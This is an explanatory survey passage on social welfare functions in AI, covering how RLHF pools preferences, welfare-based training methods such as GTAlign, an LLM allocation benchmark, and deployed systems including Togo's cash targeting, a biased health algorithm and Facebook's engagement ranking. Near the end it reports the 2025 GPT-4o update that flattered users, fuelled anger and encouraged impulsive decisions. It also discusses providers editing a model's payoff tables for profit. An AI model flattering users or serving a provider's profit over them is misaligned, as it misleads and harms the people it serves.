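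A partial remedy is to test a policy in economies that the planner did not train in. Rawat describes a 2024 study in which researchers trained a planner to set interest rates in a model of the US economy, then ran its rule in eleven other economic models. They found that inflation and output varied less than under standard rules. A tax schedule that did well in the AI Economist, TaxAgent and TaxAI would deserve more attention than one that did very well in only one of them. Agreement between models would still be weaker evidence than a comparison with real taxpayers, since all the models could share an error.

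Researchers can also avoid building a single welfare function into the planner. A 2025 climate simulation with 57 world regions, also in Rawat's survey, scores policies separately on temperature and economic output. Its developers trained a hundred planners with different weights on the two goals and kept every policy that no other policy beat on both. They also report a measure of inequality between regions alongside the results. People then choose from these policies, much as officials could choose from Kim and colleagues' short list of public health policies.

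### Rules that compete for real votes

Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022), in *Human-centred mechanism design with democratic AI*, left the choice of objective to the players. In an online investment game, each player could keep their money or put some of it into a common fund that grew and benefited the group. Some players started with more than others, and a redistribution rule determined how the proceeds were shared. The researchers trained an AI system to design a rule that would win votes, then had real players try both its rule and one designed by humans and asked which they preferred. The AI's rule won a majority. It partly made up for the unequal starting positions and gave less to players who contributed little.

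This is stronger evidence than any of the tax simulations provide, because real people briefly lived with the rule and then judged it. But winning votes is a different objective from raising welfare. Suppose one rule gives three players 6, 6 and 0, and another gives each of them 5. The first wins two votes to one, although the second is better on the sum, on maximin and on the product. Votes record only which rule each person prefers, which is the limited information that Arrow's theorem is about.

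Karten and colleagues had simulated workers elect the planner. In a group of three, two workers kept voting each other into office, and the third ended up about 25% worse off. Koster and colleagues' winning rule helped people who had started with less, but designing a rule to win votes gives a reason to help them only while there are enough of them to affect the result, so a poor minority would not have this protection.

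In a successor study in *Nature Communications*, Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) went back to a welfare objective. Their planner hands out resources from a common pool, and players decide how much to return. The researchers first trained neural networks to imitate human players, then trained the planner on these imitations to maximise the players' total payoff. With real people, the planner produced a larger surplus that was shared more evenly. It gave out more when the pool was full, and temporarily gave less to players who had failed to return their share. After studying its behaviour, the researchers wrote a similar rule that they could explain, and players preferred it to the planner. Nobody has done the same for the AI Economist's tax schedules.

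Imitating players makes the simulated people more realistic, since their behaviour comes from data, but it works less well when people have a reason to mislead the planner. Rawat cites a 2025 survey of the field, which found that such imitations are not robust against people who expect to be modelled and act strategically. Taxpayers are better placed to do this than players in a short game, because they have years to work out how and can get professional advice.

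Laboratory groups leave out other things that matter for a welfare function. The players are strangers who meet for a few minutes and can lose only a few dollars. The measured outcome is money, so the experiments test whether a rule distributes money well or is popular. None of them asked players how satisfied they were with their lives, and a bonus of a few dollars would hardly have changed the answers. A rule that fails in such a group is probably not worth trying on a city, but one that succeeds still needs a trial with real incomes, long enough for people to change their jobs, savings and opinions of the rule.

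## Language models trained or tested on welfare objectives

Unlike researchers who build planners for simulated economies, developers of language models usually don't have to write down a welfare function, but training the models still combines many people's preferences into one number.

In the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers pool people's choices between pairs of answers and train a single reward model on them. They usually ignore who made each choice. The model gives each answer one score, even if the people who judged it disagreed.

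### How pooled comparisons add people up

Reward models usually use the same logistic formula that links pleasantness scores to raters' choices. Under this formula, a person picks answer A over answer B 50% of the time if both give them equal utility, 95% of the time if A gives them 3 more units of utility, and 99.8% of the time if A gives them 6 more.

Suppose 60% of people prefer A by 3 units and 40% prefer B by 6. On average, A is worse by 0.6 units (0.6 × 3 − 0.4 × 6 = −0.6), so total utility is higher with B. But the chance that a randomly chosen person picks A is 0.6 × 0.953 + 0.4 × 0.002, or about 57%. A reward model fitted to these choices predicts 57%, so it scores A 0.29 higher than B, and a language model trained to maximise that reward gives answer A.

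The minority could not change this result by preferring B more strongly, because they already pick it 99.8% of the time. Even a preference of 600 units would barely alter the data. Choices show how strongly people feel only when people sometimes pick the answer they like less. If every preference in the example were ten times weaker (0.3 and 0.6 units), this would happen often, and 51% of the pooled choices would favour B. The result of pooled training is therefore close to the utilitarian sum when preferences are weak and close to a majority vote when they are strong.

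Collecting more comparisons of the same kind would not help, because if everyone preferred A by 0.29 units, 57% of choices would also favour A, and A would then be the better answer. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) cites a 2025 result by Gölz and colleagues that no method can, in general, recover average utility from such data.

Aouad and colleagues also work out how pooled training weights people across many comparisons, assuming that utility is linear in the features of an answer and that the differences between answers follow a bell curve. The fitted reward is then proportional to a weighted average of people's preferences, where each person's weight is the average variance of their choices. That variance is 0.045 for a choice someone makes 95% of the time and 0.0025 for one they make 99.8% of the time, so decisive people get less weight. The formula implies a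 milder effect than the researchers' conclusion that training ignores people with extremely strong preferences. A person's weight shrinks about as fast as their preference grows, so their influence levels off instead of vanishing. In the example, the minority still gets 40% of the votes.

According to a 2023 proof by Siththaranjan and colleagues, standard training amounts to a Borda count when there are more than two answers, so an answer's score depends partly on which other answers people compared it with.

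The formula also contains an interpersonal comparison, because it assumes that everyone's choices are equally noisy. Careless labellers therefore appear to have weaker preferences than careful ones. The labellers also judge which answer is better, rather than which would make them better off. OpenAI saw the difference in 2025, when an update made GPT-4o flatter its users.

### The sign estimator

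Aouad and colleagues propose changing only how training penalises errors. The standard penalty depends on how far the predicted probability is from the labeller's choice. Their sign estimator applies the same penalty whenever the reward model ranks a pair of answers the opposite way from the labeller, and none otherwise. Training therefore favours the reward model that matches the most choices.

They prove that this gives the same ranking as average utility if people's utilities are spread symmetrically around the average. Standard training can fail even then, because it fits a single reward function to thousands of pairs at once, which gives decisive people less weight.

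In the example with answers A and B, the spread is not symmetric, since the majority is 3.6 units above the average of −0.6 and the minority is 5.4 units below it. The sign estimator also picks A, because 57% of choices favour A. It can't help a smaller group with much more at stake, which is the case where a utilitarian would most want to overrule the majority.

The estimator's error shrinks with the cube root of the number of comparisons, so halving it takes about eight times as much data. Aouad and colleagues tested it on 200 simulated people, each based on a real person's answers to about 500 survey questions and played by GPT-4o mini. The simulated people compared answers in 43,834 pairs. The angle between the estimated and true average preferences was 63° with standard training and 41° with the estimator (0° is a perfect match and 90° means no relation). The share of pairs ranked wrongly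 fell from 12% to 8%, although the simulated preferences did not meet the symmetry condition. However, one language model played all 200 people, and any two of them typically differed by only about ten percentage points in how likely they were to pick a given answer. Real people may disagree more, and less symmetrically.

### Sorting people into groups

Another approach is to keep track of who made each choice. MaxMin-RLHF, a 2024 method by Chakraborty and colleagues, sorts labellers into groups with similar preferences, fits a reward model to each group, and applies maximin to the groups. Aouad and colleagues tested the sorting step to estimate average utility. Two groups worked better than standard training and better than three or five groups, perhaps because dividing the labellers further left too little data for each group. The sign estimator did better than any of these.

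Developers can also train a separate model for each group. In *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained one policy for each group of simulated users with similar tastes in how a robot should move. When labels were few and noisy, these policies scored higher on three measures of social welfare than one policy for everyone. The approach suits products that people use separately, but a model that advises a city on its budget still has to give one recommendation, so someone must decide how to weigh the groups.

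### Utilitarian training as a linear problem

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, provide a way to compare such rules. They describe each answer by a list of features, such as length or politeness, and each person by how much utility they get from a unit of each feature. A model's "impact" is the average amount of each feature that its choices deliver, compared with choosing between answers at random. Person n's welfare is then

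Uₙ = θₙ · ψ

Here θₙ lists the person's utility per unit of each feature, ψ is the model's impact, and the dot means multiplying feature by feature and adding up the results.

Welfare is linear in a model's impact, and the achievable impacts form a convex shape with flat sides. Maximising a weighted sum of everyone's welfare is therefore a linear programme, a standard type of problem. Optimising welfare directly over the model's parameters is hard because welfare is not linear in them. The problem stays linear if a planner adds conditions such as "nobody may be worse off than with random answers". Setting a floor like this gives the same solution as putting extra weight on the people who would otherwise fall below it. Raising everyone's floor as far as possible gives maximin.

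The table shows how several rules apply to a model that only chooses between A and B in the earlier example. Gains are in units of utility, relative to a coin toss.

| Rule | How often the model gives A | Gain for each person in the 60% | Gain for each person in the 40% | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise the pooled reward | 100% | 1.5 | −3 | −0.3 |
| Nash welfare | 60% | 0.3 | −0.6 | −0.06 |
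| Copy a random labeller | 57% | 0.22 | −0.44 | −0.04 |
| Maximin | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Utilitarian sum | 0% | −1.5 | 3 | 0.3 |

The third row describes pooled training before any further optimisation. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that if the questions in training resemble those in use, the trained model has the same average effect as choosing a random labeller for each question and giving that person's answer. Optimising the model hard for the reward then moves it towards the first row, which is the worst for total welfare.

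The Nash row multiplies people's expected utilities, with each person's zero set at the answer they like less. Rescaling one person's utilities doesn't change how a product ranks options, so the strengths of 3 and 6 have no effect, and each group gets its preferred answer in proportion to its size. Maximin also depends on where zero is set, and the maximin row sets it at the coin toss. If zero were the less preferred answer, maximin would give A two thirds of the time, and everyone would have an expected utility of 2.

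The utilitarian rule gives people a reason to exaggerate. If the majority claimed to prefer A by 5 units instead of 3, the sum would favour A. Copying a random labeller avoids this, since nobody can gain by naming an answer they don't want. It does so by ignoring how much people care, so in the worst case it captures almost none of the achievable welfare. Wojtowicz and colleagues found smaller losses in data on real choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot answers. For kidneys and food, people mostly agreed about what mattered but differed in how much it mattered.

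The chatbot data came from 2,387 people. Some of them were worse off under the utilitarian rule, pooled training and the random-labeller rule than they would have been with random answers. Welfare floors prevented this but lowered average welfare. A few people whose preferences conflicted with most others' accounted for that reduction.

The method needs enough comparisons from each person to estimate their preferences, knowledge of which questions the model will face, and features that cover what people care about. Wojtowicz and colleagues reduced the chatbot answers to 15 features for illustration, and acknowledge that the guarantees are only approximate if the features leave something out. Like Aouad and colleagues, they cite Harsanyi's theorem to justify adding up people's utilities, but the theorem does not supply a common unit for them. Here the unit again comes from how consistently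 people choose.

### Whose preferences to collect

These methods all need to know what people prefer, and asking them is expensive. Developers therefore often use a language model to predict some of the choices, and it predicts some people's choices better than others'. Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, use a welfare function to decide which predictions to replace with a person's real answer. They maximise

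W = Σᵢ wᵢ (Uᵢ + ε)^ρ / ρ

This is an isoelastic function with ρ = 1 − γ. The weight wᵢ can favour a group the application is meant to serve, and ε is a small constant. Uᵢ is 1 minus the model's average squared error on person i's labels in the training data. For example, if the model predicts a 70% chance that someone prefers an answer and they do, the squared error is 0.09. The algorithm estimates these errors by comparing the model with three stronger ones, then repeatedly buys the label that raises W most.

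With real labels for 20% of comparisons, the trained model achieved 75% to 86% of the improvement that real labels for every comparison would have brought. The next best method in the main comparison of methods achieved 50% to 59%. However, most of the people were synthetic, so the "real" training labels came from simulated profiles. The method also did fairly well in a small test in which 13 human raters ranked written responses by how well they suited a profile.

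The welfare function made little difference to the final model. In the two regions where Ding and colleagues varied its settings, no measure of accuracy changed by more than 0.13 percentage points, while the gain over choosing comparisons at random was at least 0.37 points. The better method of finding prediction errors seems to have mattered more than whom the function favoured.

Uᵢ measures how accurately the data represent a person, not how well that person's life goes. Ding and colleagues' model also receives the user's profile and predicts that user's preferences, so it does not have to choose between people. If a model had to give everyone the same answer, that answer could always go against the minority's preferences, even if every label were correct.

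A chatbot can also collect preferences while someone is using it. Park, Donahue and Raghavan (2026), in *When to Ask a Question*, study how many questions it should ask before answering. Each question takes the user's time, but without questions the chatbot has to guess, and its guesses suit people with common tastes. In their model, a utilitarian chatbot asks nothing if few enough people have uncommon tastes, because the benefit to them does not outweigh the time everyone else would spend answering.

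They tested the idea on 5,000 people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi, counting each person's top two as liked and the rest as disliked. A user's utility was 10, minus 0.3 for each question and 1 for each wrong guess. Four questions gave the highest average utility. The best number of questions rose to nine at an inequality aversion of γ = 5 and to ten at γ = 10. Asking all ten questions gives everyone a utility of 7. With four questions, a user gets 6.8 or less if the chatbot guesses wrong at least twice.

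In Park and colleagues' theoretical model, where a question is penalised as much as a wrong guess, the best number of questions can rise with concern for the worst off (γ) and then fall back to zero. It falls because questions with that penalty do not benefit someone for whom every guess is wrong.

### GTAlign and the model's own welfare

GTAlign, a training method by Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *GTALIGN*, treats a conversation as a game with two parties, the user and the language model. In their example, a user asks a vague question and gets a quick answer, which is worth 1 to each party. If the model first asks for details, the user can ask a better question and get a fuller answer, worth 3 to each. They train the model to write out a table of such payoffs before it responds, find the combination with the highest geometric mean, and answer accordingly. The reward in training is

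W = √(U × L)

where U is the user's welfare and L is the model's. This is Nash welfare for two parties. The table shows the weights that make up each score.

| Component | User's welfare, U | Model's welfare, L |
|---|---|---|
| Answer quality | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Length within a target range | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Short reasoning | 0.3 | none |
| Reasoning in the required format | none | 0.2 |
| Quality of the payoff table | none | 0.2 |

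The length target is 100 to 1,000 tokens (pieces of words) for the user and 500 to 1,500 for the model. L is closer to a list of the developers' requirements, and no part of it measures how well things go for the model. 40% of it concerns the format and the payoff table that GTAlign itself introduces. If U and L are both 0.5, getting the format right raises L to 0.7, which increases the reward as much as raising U, the user's welfare, to 0.7 would.

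Zhu and colleagues trained a small model with 3 billion parameters on four sets of prompts: mathematics, writing, ambiguous questions and safety. Social welfare was on average 7.2% higher with GTAlign than with the best alternative reward, which is unsurprising because GTAlign was trained to maximise social welfare. By the researchers' own measure, users usually fared better when the model was trained on U alone, which leaves out the model's welfare. User welfare was then higher on three of the four sets, including ambiguous questions (0.74 against 0.66 with GTAlign) and safety (0.75 against 0.62), but lower on mathematics (0.38 against 0.42).

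But that measure is also doubtful. GTAlign's answers scored higher for quality on all four sets (0.98 against 0.73 on safety), so their lower user welfare scores can only come from the half of U that covers length and reasoning. Many users would surely prefer the higher-quality answers.

Three human raters also gave GTAlign an average score of 4.15 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 3.46 for the original model and 3.73 for a version trained to imitate good examples. The study did not include the model trained on U alone, so it can't show whether L benefited people.

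The provider can also steer the model after training by pausing it once it has written the payoff table, changing the numbers and letting it continue. Zhu and colleagues use this to adjust answers to suit the pricing plan, since a provider that charges a flat fee saves money on short answers, while one that charges per token earns more from long ones. They recognise that a provider could put its own profit ahead of users, but argue that an explicit table makes this easier to audit and that the geometric mean falls to zero if the user gets nothing. However, the table helps with auditing only if outsiders can inspect it, and the geometric mean does little to protect users when the provider can edit their payoffs.

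### The Social Welfare Function benchmark

GTAlign trains a model to maximise a welfare formula. In *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025) tested how existing models share things out without being trained for it. They told each of 20 models that it was the mayor of a small town and had to assign tasks to 12 members. The chosen member earned a commission whether or not they succeeded. If the member failed, the mayor could reassign the task.

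The members were smaller language models, and the tasks were mathematics problems and questions that required combining several facts. Each of 63 runs contained 50 tasks on which the same members tended to do well, so the mayor could not get the highest return by sharing the work equally. The score was

(1 − G) × (tasks solved / total cost)

Here G is the Gini coefficient of the number of tasks each member received, and the second factor is the return on investment. Cost depends on how long a member's answers are and how fast it produces them. The table compares the best and worst models with four simple rules.

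| Allocator | Equality (1 − G) | Return | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give each task to whoever has had fewest | 0.96 | 38.9 | 36.46 |
| Favour the members with the highest return | 0.25 | 122.2 | 31.24 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 (best model) | 0.59 | 53.9 | 30.13 |
| Choose at random | 0.82 | 33.8 | 27.63 |
| GPT-5-High (worst model) | 0.42 | 44.3 | 17.97 |
| Choose among the six with the highest return | 0.53 | 34.3 | 17.01 |

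Only five of the 20 models beat random allocation, and none beat either of the top two rules. Shi and colleagues conclude that most models have a strong utilitarian preference for productivity over equality. But none of the models reached 60% of the return that the second rule achieved, and all of them shared tasks less equally than random allocation did. That looks more like poor allocation than a firm commitment to productivity. "Utilitarian" is also misleading here, because if each task is worth the same to whoever receives it, the utilitarian sum does not depend on who receives it.

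Part of the problem was that some models relied too much on initial test scores. The mayor started with a table of each member's scores on standard tests, and later received reports of how members were actually performing. GPT-5-High's allocations had a correlation of 0.80 with the initial scores, compared with 0.56 for DeepSeek-V3-0324. Doing well in general conversation did not help much. GPT-5-High was near the top of a popular chatbot ranking based on pooled human votes, and DeepSeek-V3-0324 was 25th.

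### Whether task counts measure welfare

Shi and colleagues treat tasks as opportunities to work, which is reasonable for something like sharing out shifts among casual workers. But as a measure of people's welfare, the benchmark leaves out the effort work takes and the greater benefit of pay to someone who is poor. It also counts failed attempts as welfare because they earn a commission too, so a mayor who keeps choosing members that fail produces more welfare by this measure.

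The score resembles Sen's Gini-adjusted average, but both of Sen's factors describe the same quantity, whereas here one describes how the mayor distributes tasks and the other describes how cheaply the members solve them. A high score means that work was shared fairly evenly and done cheaply, but it is weak evidence of how well off anyone is.

The prompt also instructed the mayor to be fair and efficient but did not include the scoring formula. A model that gave return more weight than the formula does would lose points for that value judgement, even if it made no mistake.

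### How prompts changed the allocations

Shi and colleagues then varied the prompt. When they limited nine models to a single sentence of reasoning, nearly all of them shared tasks less equally. The researchers report that return improved, but in their detailed results it rose for only five of the nine, so shorter reasoning did not reliably increase efficiency.

They also tried four kinds of persuasion on the five best and five worst models. Threatening a penalty for high inequality raised equality by 0.08 on average and lowered return by 6.3, for a net gain of 1.5 points. Promising a reward for equal sharing had a similar effect. Appeals to evidence and appeals to fairness as a value each added about half a point. The effects varied a great deal between models. The threat raised equality by 0.23 for Claude Sonnet 4, but lowered the overall score of Hunyuan-TurboS.

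This sensitivity would be a problem in a real planner, because whoever writes the prompt could change the distribution without openly changing the welfare function. It also makes the benchmark a limited measure of a model's values, since a few sentences can make the same model look more or less egalitarian. No persuasive prompt raised any model to the equalising rule's score. The highest score was 34.7, from DeepSeek-V3-0324 with the promised reward.

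The 20 models date from March to September 2025 and much stronger ones have since replaced them, so the ranking is out of date. A current model given the formula might well beat the equalising rule. But an organisation that has chosen a formula can program the allocation directly instead of relying on a language model to estimate the trade-off. It can then use the model for a part that is harder to program, such as predicting who will do each task well.

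## What deployed systems show

As of December 2026, no government or company appears to run an AI system that estimates everyone's wellbeing and maximises a social welfare function of the results. The systems in use do only part of this. Some estimate a single welfare input, such as poverty or illness, and officials use the estimates to decide whom to help. Others maximise a narrow proxy, such as comments on a post, because someone at the company thought it correlated with users' wellbeing. These systems do much less than the planners in the simulations, but they affect real people, who may respond in ways the designers didn't expect.

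### Cash transfers in Togo

Novissi, an emergency cash programme in Togo, is probably the best-documented case of a government using machine learning to decide who gets money. Aiken, Bellue and colleagues (2022), in *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid*, describe how it began in April 2020, when lockdowns stopped many people from working. People registered by mobile phone, and those who qualified received a little over $20 a month through their phones. Togo had no register of poor households, so in the first phase the government used its voter list and paid people around the capital, Lomé, whose occupation was listed as informal. About 510,000 people received money, but they were not necessarily the poorest in the country.

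The government then wanted to reach the rural poor, and worked with the charity GiveDirectly and the researchers to find them. They used a wealth map made from satellite images to identify the 100 poorest of Togo's 397 cantons, the country's smallest administrative areas. Within those cantons, a model trained on survey answers ranked phone subscribers by poverty, based on records of their phone use. Its predictions correlated with the survey measures at 0.41 to 0.46. There was enough money for 29% of people in the chosen cantons.

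Aiken and colleagues compared this method with the alternatives by the share of the poorest 29% each would miss, which they call the exclusion error. They did this for the rural programme and for a hypothetical nationwide one.

| How recipients are chosen | Poor people missed, rural programme | Poor people missed, nationwide programme |
|---|---|---|
| Phone model | 53% | 50% |
| Poorest prefectures (large districts) | 61% | 55% |
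| Poorest cantons | 67% | 52% |
| Informal workers, as in the first phase | 78% | 76% |
| Poorest occupations | 59% | 48% |
| Lowest spending on calls and texts | 68% | 60% |
| Register of household assets | 70% | 46% |
| Register with a ten-question poverty score | no data | 40% |
| Register with a full proxy means test | no data | 37% |
| At random | 70% | 71% |

A proxy means test predicts consumption from facts about a household that are easy to check. Togo could not have used any of the three register methods in 2020, because it would first have had to visit every household. Of the methods it could have used, the phone model did best in the rural programme. It missed 53% of poor people, compared with 67% when choosing by canton, a reduction of 21%. In the nationwide programme its advantage over choosing by canton was only 4%, and paying all agricultural workers would have worked slightly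 better. The best register would have missed 37% of the poor, compared with 50% for the phone model, although Aiken and colleagues think this overstates the register's accuracy, because a real one goes out of date.

The phone model would still have missed 53% of the poorest 29% of people. Because the comparison assumes as many recipients as there are poor people, 53% of the payments would also have gone to people outside that group. Both figures depend on a proxy means test, which the researchers used to define "poor" because the phone survey for the rural programme couldn't measure consumption. The test captures about 48% of the variation in consumption.

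The advantage also depended on recent data. When the model or the phone records were about 18 months old, the share of payments reaching the poor fell by 10% to 14%, nearly as much as the model had gained over geographic targeting. A government that never retrained the model could soon do better by using geographic targeting instead.

### The welfare comparison

Aiken and colleagues also used a social welfare function, but to judge the methods afterwards, not to train the model. They applied the isoelastic function to people's consumption, so that an extra dollar counts for more the less someone consumes. They then added up the results for a fixed budget of $4 million and 154,238 registered people. Paying everyone equally would give each person $26, while paying only 29% of them would give about $89 each. For each method, they looked for the share of people to pay that gave the highest total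 welfare.

The phone model performed best in the rural programme. In the nationwide programme, it reached about the same maximum as geographic targeting and the asset register. Every method beat paying everyone the same amount, provided the planner chose the number of recipients well.

The phone model can do more good per dollar than a universal payment despite its 53% error rate. Suppose a dollar does three times as much good for a poor recipient as for anyone else, and ignore the diminishing value of larger payments. A universal payment sends 29% of the money to the poor, so the average dollar does 0.29 × 3 + 0.71 × 1 = 1.58 units of good. The phone model sends 47% to the poor, which raises the average to 0.47 × 3 + 0.53 × 1 = 1.94. With perfect information, the average would be 3. The model therefore captures about a quarter of the possible improvement, which is worthwhile when the alternative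 is waiting a year for a register.

However, the comparison uses data only on people with phones. People without phones add nothing to the total under any of the methods, so the function cannot account for the harm of leaving them out.

### Who the programme missed

The researchers acknowledge this limitation and list the steps at which people dropped out. Recipients needed a voter card, which roughly 87% of adults had, and access to a phone. In the 2018–2019 survey, 65% of people interviewed owned a phone and 85% lived in a household with one. In rural areas, 71% of men but only 33% of women owned one. Several people could register on the same phone with their own SIM cards, so not owning a phone didn't always exclude someone.

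These figures show that a programme can reach far fewer women than men even when its model treats the men and women in its data alike. Aiken and colleagues found that the model didn't wrongly exclude women more often than men, and that it produced no significant exclusion errors for particular ethnic groups.

Registration was a larger obstacle than the algorithm. About 40% of voters in the eligible cantons tried to register, and 72% of those succeeded, after four attempts on average. 27% of registrations did not match any phone records, perhaps often because the person had bought a new SIM card. If these rates held for poor voters and were independent, the programme would have selected about one in ten of them (0.40 × 0.72 × 0.73 × 0.47). A perfect model would have raised that to about one in five, while registering everyone and keeping the imperfect model would have raised it to about one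 in three. The calculation is rough because the obstacles overlap, but it suggests that radio advertising and help with the forms would have done more for the poor than better machine learning.

The payments seem to have improved food security and mental health. Surveys in the 2023 evaluation by Aiken, Bellue and colleagues showed these gains, but the phone data did not.

### People who know the rule

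Novissi's phone records came from March to September 2020, before the rural phase began, so people had little chance to change their behaviour to qualify. A permanent programme would give them that chance. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) collects examples from ordinary poverty programmes. After a census asked whether households owned a flat-screen television, people under-reported owning one by 16% in a follow-up survey. In Colombia, local officials learned the eligibility formula, and the manipulation that followed was worth 7% of the national health and social security budget.

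*Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) reports the latest results of an experiment on how people game algorithms, run with 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi. The researchers built an app modelled on Kenyan lending apps, which decide how much to lend by analysing how applicants use their phones. One fraudster worked out a lender's formula with 30 SIM cards and took $30,000 in a day. Each week the researchers' app recorded calls, texts and other activity, and paid people according to a rule. Some rules offered money for one behaviour, such as each text sent. Others offered up to 1,000 Kenyan shillings, about $10, if the app classified the person as, say, a high earner.

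The single-behaviour weeks showed how hard each behaviour is to fake. The researchers assume that a person who would naturally send x texts, and who instead sends x′, bears a cost of c(x′ − x)²/2. If the rule pays β for each text, the best choice is

x′ = x + β/c

The standard rule for guessing income took 0.395 cents off the payment for every text sent, because high earners sent fewer, and added 0.625 cents for every call made. The estimated c was 0.035 for texts and 0.480 for calls. The formula therefore predicts that an average person who knows the rule will send about 11 fewer texts a week but make only one extra call, with no change in their actual income.

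Manipulation does damage because people differ in how easily they can game the rule. If everybody sent 11 fewer texts, the planner could correct for it by changing the constant in the rule. But someone at the 90th percentile of ability to game the rule found it about twice as easy as someone at the 10th, and people who described themselves as good with technology found it about 9% easier than the rest. After manipulation, the number of texts a person sends depends on their skill and effort at gaming as well as their income.

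Björkegren and colleagues therefore trained a second rule that anticipates the response. An ordinary rule picks α and β to minimise the average of (y − α − βx)², where y is the payment a person ought to get. The new rule minimises the average of

(y − α − β(x + β/c))²

with c varying from person to person. In practice, this reduces the weight on behaviours that are easy to fake. For income, the deduction per text sent fell from 0.395 to 0.107 cents, while the payment per call barely changed.

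They then randomly assigned people to one rule or the other, and either kept the rule secret or showed it to them with a calculator for working out their payment. The table gives the typical error in weekly payments across all the characteristics the app tried to guess.

| | Standard rule | Rule that anticipates gaming |
|---|---|---|
| Kept secret | $3.78 | $3.71 |
| Shown to participants | $4.64 | $4.13 |

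Disclosure made the standard rule 23% less accurate, but switching to the other rule at the same time limited the loss to 9%. Under disclosure, the two rules differed significantly in the statistical sense across all characteristics together, though not for income alone. When the rules were secret, people trying to look like high earners often guessed wrong, and on average they sent more texts rather than fewer.

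This is good evidence that a planner can publish its formula without losing most of its accuracy, which matters for public programmes, where applicants may have a right to know why they were refused. But neither rule was accurate. The average payment was under $4, so the typical error was about as large as the payment. Phone use explained only about 3% of the variation in income in this fairly uniform sample.

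A planner could also keep its rule secret and retrain it whenever people adapt, as many companies do. In simulations based on the Kenyan data, this approach performed almost as well as the new rule after about four rounds, then got worse. For the rule that predicted intelligence, performance eventually fell below its starting level. Asking people hypothetical questions may be a cheaper way to measure how hard it is to game a rule than running an experiment. In a 2026 online appendix, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight replace the experimental measurements with answers to such questions. They estimate that this would achieve about four fifths of the predicted improvement for income and none for intelligence.

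### Health spending in place of health

A proxy can also fail when nobody tries to game it. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines software that American health systems use to find patients who need extra care, such as a dedicated nurse. The software was meant to improve the health of people with complex illnesses. It ranked patients by the predicted cost of their care, which seems a sensible proxy because sick people usually cost more to treat.

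But spending on Black patients was about $1,800 a year lower than on white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Unequal access to care is one likely reason. At the large hospital in the study, patients with scores in the top 3% automatically qualified for the programme. Black patients at that threshold had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. If the hospital had given equally sick patients equal priority, the Black share of those who automatically qualified would have risen from 17.7% to 46.5%.

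The software did not use race as an input, and it predicted costs about equally well for both groups. Its developers could have tested it on new patients and found nothing wrong, because the fault was in what they had chosen to predict. The researchers found the problem because they had both the software's scores and the medical records for the same people.

They then trained new models on the same data and changed only the target. Black patients made up 14.1% of the top 3% when the target was total cost, and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions. The software's manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients nationally and found that Black patients had 48,772 more chronic conditions in total than white patients with the same scores. A target that combined predicted health and predicted cost cut that excess by 84%, to 7,758.

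The repair was easy only because the hospital already had a better measure of need. That measure is also a proxy. Medical records include only the conditions a doctor has diagnosed, so people who rarely see a doctor still look healthier than they are. A wellbeing estimate based on what people spend, or on what a government spends on them, could go wrong in the same way as the original software.

### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

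In January 2018, Facebook changed how it ranks posts, and gave wellbeing as a reason. It cited research in which people who talked to friends on social media felt better, while those who passively scrolled felt worse. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told product teams to aim for "meaningful social interactions" instead of relevant content. Adam Mosseri, who ran the news feed, explained in *Bringing People Closer Together* (2018) that Facebook would predict which posts people would want to discuss with their friends and rank them higher.

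*Aligning AI Optimization to Community Well-Being* (Stray, 2020) reconstructs Facebook's objective from public statements. Facebook asked a panel of thousands of people which content they had found most meaningful, then built a model to predict meaningful interactions from past behaviour and the content of a post. The company accepted a drop in use, estimating that related changes, mostly to video, had reduced the time people spent on Facebook by about 5%, or 50 million hours a day, in the last quarter of 2017.

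Facebook's proxy for wellbeing relied on the assumptions that meaningful interactions improve wellbeing, that a model can predict which interactions are meaningful, and that comments and shares are a fair sign of them. CBS News reports from leaked documents that a reshare earned a post 5 points and a comment earned it 15, or 30 if the comment included a photo, video or link. The points did not depend on whether the comments were kind, so a post that started an argument with 20 plain comments earned 300 points, the same as one that 60 people reshared.

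Publishers and political parties shifted their posts towards outrage to attract an audience. A Facebook researcher wrote in December 2019 that users were "posting ever more outrageous things" to get comments and reactions. Another memo, from the month before, linked angry and laughing reactions with low-quality news, misinformation and toxic posts about politics and health. By the company's own measure, the change looked like a success. According to an internal note from the same month, reported by CNN in a story carried by KVIA, it had quickly helped with Facebook's engagement problem.

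Employees noticed the divergence by studying the posts themselves, since it did not show in the points. The public learned of it in 2021, when Frances Haugen, a former product manager, gave internal documents to Congress. Facebook had made some changes by then. Gizmodo's index of the leaked papers includes a launch notice for replacing "downstream impact" for civic and health posts. Downstream impact is the credit a post gets for the interactions it may cause as people pass it on. The Washington Post reported in 2021 that Facebook had also cut the weight of an angry reaction, once five times that of a like, to zero by September 2020.

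The evidence shows that the new objective rewarded angrier content, but it doesn't establish that users became less happy. Stray points out that the effects on wellbeing happen outside Facebook, where the company doesn't observe them, and that the company never published whether even the survey measure of meaningful interactions had improved. The link between chatting with friends and feeling better may also have held only while nobody was trying to provoke people into commenting.

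### The GPT-4o update that flattered its users

OpenAI's withdrawal of a GPT-4o update in 2025 is a similar case that ended much faster. The company finished releasing the update to ChatGPT users on 25 April. According to OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the aim was to make the model's personality feel more intuitive and effective. The model instead became sycophantic. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

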